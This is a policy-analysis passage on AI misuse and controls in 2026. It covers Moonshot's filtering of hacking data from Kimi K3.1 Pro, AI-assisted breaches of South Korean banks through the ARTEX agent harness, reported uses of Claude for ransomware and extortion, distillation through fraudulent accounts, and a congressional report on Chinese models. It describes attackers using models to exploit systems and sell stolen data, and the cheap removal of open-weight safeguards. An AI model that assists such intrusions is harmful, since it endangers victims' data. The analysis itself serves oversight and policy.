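Even a closed model can have different safety controls on different clouds. Anthropic normally requires human review of automatic safety flags in its security program, but Amazon Bedrock doesn't yet support this. Anthropic therefore offers the program on Bedrock only to customers who already have an exemption from data retention. It can set that limit because Amazon sells Claude with Anthropic's permission.

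### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried a control that stays with the weights. Before publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed cybersecurity material from the additional training that follows the main stage and from the tasks used for reinforcement learning. *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a summary on the Korean PyTorch forum, reports that the model's score on Moonshot's own exploit test fell from 90.5% to 81.0% after the removal.

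*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the previous model's score as 33%. The new model gained 48 points with the filtering and would have gained 57.5 without it, so the filtering removed about a sixth of the improvement. The test is Moonshot's own, and its scores aren't comparable with those from the British and American assessment of Kimi K3.

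The filtering did not obviously weaken the model's ordinary programming. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agents that work through a command line, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. On Moonshot's own test of long coding tasks, the score rose from 56% for Kimi K3 to 61%. However, the new model also had much more reinforcement learning than Kimi K3, which could hide a loss from the filtering. Measuring the filtering's effect would require running the same coding tests on filtered and unfiltered versions of the model.

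The model probably kept so much of its hacking ability for two reasons. Moonshot built it on the same base model as Kimi K3, so the filtering couldn't remove what it had already learned in its main training stage. Exploit development also relies on skills that any good coding agent needs, such as reading unfamiliar programs and working out why they crash. Removing those skills would make the model much less useful to its customers.

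Filtering the main training stage as well might remove more, but would require training a new base model. Anyone with enough chips and suitable data could try to train the missing skills back in. For someone who only wants to use the model, filtering is harder to avoid than a screen because there is no separate program to switch off.

Even when filtered, Kimi K3.1 Pro is much more useful to an attacker than its predecessor, Kimi K3. Moonshot also charges a third less for it, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens.

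## Incident reports and official investigations

The best-documented crime involving low-cost models is a series of attacks on South Korean financial firms in the autumn of 2026. The attacker's main model was among the cheapest on the market, but the free software that supplied most of the skill probably mattered more than the model's price. People in the United States also use cheap Chinese models for a lot of legitimate work, and a congressional report published in November warns that American companies are becoming dependent on them.

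### The attacks in South Korea

The breaches came to light on 30 September. By 6 October they had exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more institutions, according to *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026). Two banks accounted for nearly all of them. *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) reports 25,000 people affected at Shinhan Bank and 40,000 at Yegaram Savings Bank. KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 affected customers and Hana Bank 89.

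A week later the total had reached 16 firms and about 100,000 records, as Park (2026) reports in *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*. The victims included banks, consumer lenders, payment companies and cryptocurrency businesses. The records contained names, contact details and national identity numbers. Regulators found no evidence that account or card numbers had leaked, and they had not yet established whether the same group had attacked all 16 firms.

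Most of what is publicly known about the attacker comes from *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), a report by the American security company CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike traced the attacks it studied to a server running ARTEX, a Chinese program for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission in order to find weaknesses. ARTEX is a harness with no model of its own. 정 (2026) explains in *韓 금융사 해킹 악용 정황 'ARTEX'는 中 AI 보안도구* that users can connect it to Claude, GPT, DeepSeek or other models.

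The attacker mainly connected ARTEX to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and also used Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and the American model Grok 4.6 in Claude Code sessions. Headlines about a hacker using Claude can therefore mislead, because Claude Code is Anthropic's harness but at least some of these sessions ran on other companies' models. Anthropic screens only requests that reach its own servers. Coker reports that the attacker asked Claude where to sell the stolen data, but it isn't clear which model answered.

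CrowdStrike has only moderate confidence that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money. In one session, the user requested a CV for a 26-year-old after giving a birth date that would make that person 19. Lee (2026), in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*, reports that police had linked 28 internet addresses to the attacks and believed most were used to hide the attacker's location. As of 8 October, the authorities had not named or charged anyone, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools*.

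The motive is also uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026), which relays reporting by the security news site BleepingComputer, says the logs contain no specific plan to make money. The lack of a plan could still fit CrowdStrike's assessment if the attacker looked for buyers only after taking the data.

### Price, skill and weak defenses

Coker's and Lee's accounts of CrowdStrike's findings include no estimate of what the attacker spent on models. The nearest figure comes from EverSpin, a South Korean security company that ran ARTEX against its own demonstration application. The run took 22 seconds, used about 44,000 tokens and cost less than a dollar, according to *금융권 AI 해킹, 1달러·22초만에 가능* (박, 2026).

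On the attacker's main model, a run of that size would cost far less than a dollar. The table shows the cost of 44,000 tokens at posted prices. The lower figure is the cost if all the tokens are fresh input, and the higher figure is the cost if they are all output.

| Model | One run | 10,000 runs, at most |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, peak hours | $0.01–0.05 | $528 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $0.09–0.44 | $4,400 |
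| Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.35–1.76 | $17,600 |

A demonstration application is probably easier to attack than a bank, so the real attacks may have used many more tokens per target. The attacker also seems to have bought access to DeepSeek through a reseller, which may have charged different prices. Almost anyone could pay for a single attempt with any of these models, but the price matters more to someone who wants to try thousands of targets, because $17,600 would deter many amateurs and $528 would deter few.

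The saving in skill and time looks much larger. Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's work on tracking attackers, rated this attacker's technical skill as very low and doubted that the person could have carried out the attacks alone. *아마추어 해커에게 시중은행들이 털린 이유…AI가 바꾼 해킹 경제학* (박 and 윤, 2026) also quotes the founder of Armis, another security company, as saying that finding a weakness and writing the code to exploit it once took a week and now takes seven minutes. A 40-hour week would cost $4,800 at Ord's rate of $120 an hour for a software engineer. Even if the real saving is a tenth of that, $480 is hundreds of times the gap between the cheapest and most expensive runs in the table.

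Meyers rated the attacker's skill as low partly because the attacker left session histories and other records in folders that anyone could open. That shows carelessness, which isn't quite the same as a lack of hacking skill, and the attacker did take some trouble to hide behind other addresses. CrowdStrike could identify the models only because it found those files. A more careful criminal using the same models might have left no sign of them, so the publicly known cases probably include too many amateurs.

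Much of the skill came from whoever wrote ARTEX. 정 reports that the program had won a Chinese competition for attack and defense agents a month earlier. The attacker relied mostly on V4.1 Flash even though GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model for hacking in CAISI's tests, was available. The attacker may not have needed the strongest model for these targets. Meyers said the attacks used no new technique, and 최 (2026) writes in *AI가 은행을 뚫었다?* that AI sped up searching and repetitive work people already did by hand.

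Regulators inspected 555 financial companies and found weaknesses in the defenses of 130, including missing security updates and a lack of round-the-clock monitoring. The chairman of the Financial Services Commission admitted that the official response had been inadequate "even in some very basic areas". The government is considering loosening the rules on separating internal networks so that firms can use outside AI tools for defense.

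The inspection figures don't show how much the deficiencies contributed. If they made no difference, and all 16 affected firms were among the 555 inspected, about four of the 16 should be among the 130 with deficiencies. A much higher number would be good evidence that basic failures determined which firms lost data, but Park's report doesn't give that number. The deficiencies were most common at payment companies and online investment firms, while the largest reported losses were at a major bank and a savings bank.

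Sellers' controls had little chance of stopping this attacker. If access did go through a reseller, DeepSeek would see the reseller's account and might not know who was behind a request. DeepSeek could close that account, but other companies can host V4.1 Flash because it is an open-weight model. The developer of ARTEX added a ban on malicious use after the attacks and then stopped publishing new versions, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026). By then, observers had found the program on hundreds of servers around the world, according to 김 and 최's *금융권 해킹 연루 AI 도구, 수백 대 서버서 포착…해커 신원 추적(종합)* (2026). Ending publication doesn't remove those copies.

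On this evidence, reducing the skill needed for the attacks mattered more than price, and limited skill was enough because defenses were weak. A low price may explain how one person could try so many firms so quickly, but testing that would require the attacker's bills and a list of failed attempts.

### Misuse reports from developers

Earlier cases also suggest that AI-assisted crime doesn't depend on cheap tokens. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a person who appeared to have little ability to write malicious software had used Claude to develop ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay, and sold it for $400 to $1,200. In another case, an offender used Claude Code against at least 17 organizations and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. Claude was not a low-cost model at the time, but one payment of that size would buy a very large number of tokens.

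Such reports have the opposite limitation to the South Korean investigation. A developer can examine accounts on its own service, including those of careful criminals, but it can't see what people do with downloaded models or other companies' products. A rise in reported cases could mean more crime, better detection or more customers. Developers also choose which cases to publish, and a report about a banned account both warns the public and advertises the company's monitoring.

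### Copying a model through its answers

Rival developers can also use fraudulent accounts for distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Many companies distill their own models to make small ones more capable, but Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

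Buying that many answers is fairly cheap. If each averaged 1,000 tokens, they would cost $400,000 at Claude Opus 5's output price of $25 per million tokens, or $160,000 at GPT-6.2 Sol's output price, not counting input. A developer that cuts its prices therefore also makes its models cheaper to copy, and it has to rely on finding and closing the accounts used to copy them.

That is difficult because the volume per account can look ordinary. The accounts in Anthropic's figures averaged about 670 exchanges each, as many calls as 17 of the 40-call runs in the first section. A normal programmer could make that many in a few days. Some accounts may have been much busier than average, but a limit on each account's use would probably miss many of the rest. The seller has to keep records and look for patterns that many accounts share, such as similar prompts or payment details.

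Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and a count of exchanges doesn't show how much the copying improved their models. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the copied answers. Copying also can't fully explain DeepSeek's low costs, because much of the saving comes from its models' internal design, which Claude's answers don't reveal.

US politicians have nevertheless made copying central to their case against cheap Chinese models. In an April letter to Airbnb, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) accused Chinese laboratories of "large-scale theft" and opened an investigation into American companies that use the resulting models.

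### The congressional report on Chinese models

The committee ran the investigation jointly with the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party and published the results on 20 November as *Beijing's AI Playbook*. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, the two committees requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They also reviewed internal model evaluations, received classified briefings, and consulted AI developers and security executives. The investigation drew on a September advisory from the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI as well.

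The three companies are a small, deliberate selection. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) notes that the committees call them "illustrative, not exhaustive". The companies' records can show why these firms chose Chinese models, but not how common the choice is. The AI developers consulted may have competed with the models under investigation, and readers can't check the classified material.

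#### Why companies use them

The committees found that companies choose Chinese open-weight models because the models are cheap, easy to customize and close to the best in performance. They also concluded that American developers offer no open-weight model that competes on both price and performance. The chairmen had already acknowledged these advantages of the Chinese models in July, in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026).

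Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that one handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, while another summarizes roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had spent at least $5,000 each on computing and operation for 25 families of Chinese models it had deployed. It estimated that replacing one of them, which was embedded in a larger system, could take six months.

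Price alone no longer explains such choices well. Suppose each of Airbnb's 250,000 daily summaries needs 3,000 tokens of input and 200 of output. At posted prices, this would cost about $100 a day on GPT-6 Luna and between $143 and $285 on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, depending on the hour. A closed American model can now be cheaper than a Chinese one bought by the token, although Airbnb would pay neither price because it runs Qwen on rented servers. But OpenAI doesn't let customers download Luna, train it further and keep running the same version indefinitely.

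Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had never paid a Chinese model developer. This makes it hard to measure the use of Chinese models from spending data. Ramp's count of businesses using open-weight or Chinese models, for example, could easily miss a company that downloads a model for free and runs it on a rented American server.

#### Subsidy and dependence

The committees say leading Chinese developers are losing a lot of money and survive with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing. China's government has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". The committees expect low prices to create dependence that China can later exploit. They compare this with Huawei, the telecommunications company whose cheap equipment spread through American networks before Congress funded a $5 billion program to remove it.

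Subsidized computing in China can lower the price of a Chinese API, but it doesn't directly reduce what Airbnb pays for servers in the United States. Any subsidy reaches Airbnb through the free model, which the developer has already paid to train. A developer can also lose a lot of money overall while selling tokens at a profit, as DeepSeek's early figures for R1 suggest.

The committees argue that cheap access is already ending. Some new licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. DeepSeek's August price rise fits this argument, though a chip shortage would explain it equally well. These changes cannot disable copies that companies already have, but they would cut off access to cheap successors, which is a serious loss when a model becomes outdated within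 months.

The committees accept that running a model on American servers also greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. Their remaining concern is that a model may behave in harmful ways that ordinary tests miss. Such behavior could be hard to trace because other companies can modify a model, rename it and build it into products without saying where it came from.

*Beijing's AI Playbook* treats the South Korean attacks as "an early warning" about freely available hacking ability. The committees estimate that removing the safeguards from GLM-5.3 would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. They also write that it is no longer safe to assume Chinese models are six months behind American ones in cybersecurity. Their example is that GLM-5.3 matched a restricted American model from five months earlier, a gap within UK AISI's estimate of four to seven months. The South Korean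 attacker also used an American model, so the case is only partly about China.

#### The proposals and the replies

The recommendations cover building an American alternative, knowing which models are in use, sharing information about threats, penalizing illicit copying, and setting lasting rules with allies. IANS reports that the chairmen want a national effort to develop American models that companies can download and adapt.

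An American open-weight model would reduce dependence on China, but it would have the same weakness as GLM-5.3 once someone removed its safeguards. If it were also better at hacking, it could increase the danger the committees describe. The developer could limit that danger by filtering hacking material from the training data, although Moonshot's attempt with Kimi K3.1 Pro removed only a small part of the model's hacking ability.

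Knowing which models are in use would help companies replace one that turned out to be unsafe. It would do little against criminals, who have no reason to disclose what they run. Penalties for copying could deter companies with American customers or assets, but proving a case would require linking fraudulent accounts to the developer that ordered them. Sharing information about threats has fewer drawbacks. 최 cites the security company S2W's finding that many of the addresses used in the South Korean attacks had almost no history in international threat databases. Faster reports from the first victims might therefore have helped the others.

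Smalley (2026) writes in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that none of the three American companies immediately responded to a request for comment. In August, before the report appeared, Chinese industry experts called the investigation politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers (Global Times, *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI*, 2026).

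Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper, and both committee chairmen are Republicans who have campaigned for tougher policy on China, so neither side is neutral. The warning about costs is plausible for firms like DoorDash, which would have to rebuild working systems. But for a company that pays by the token for a small general-purpose model, the September price cuts have made switching to an American seller much cheaper.
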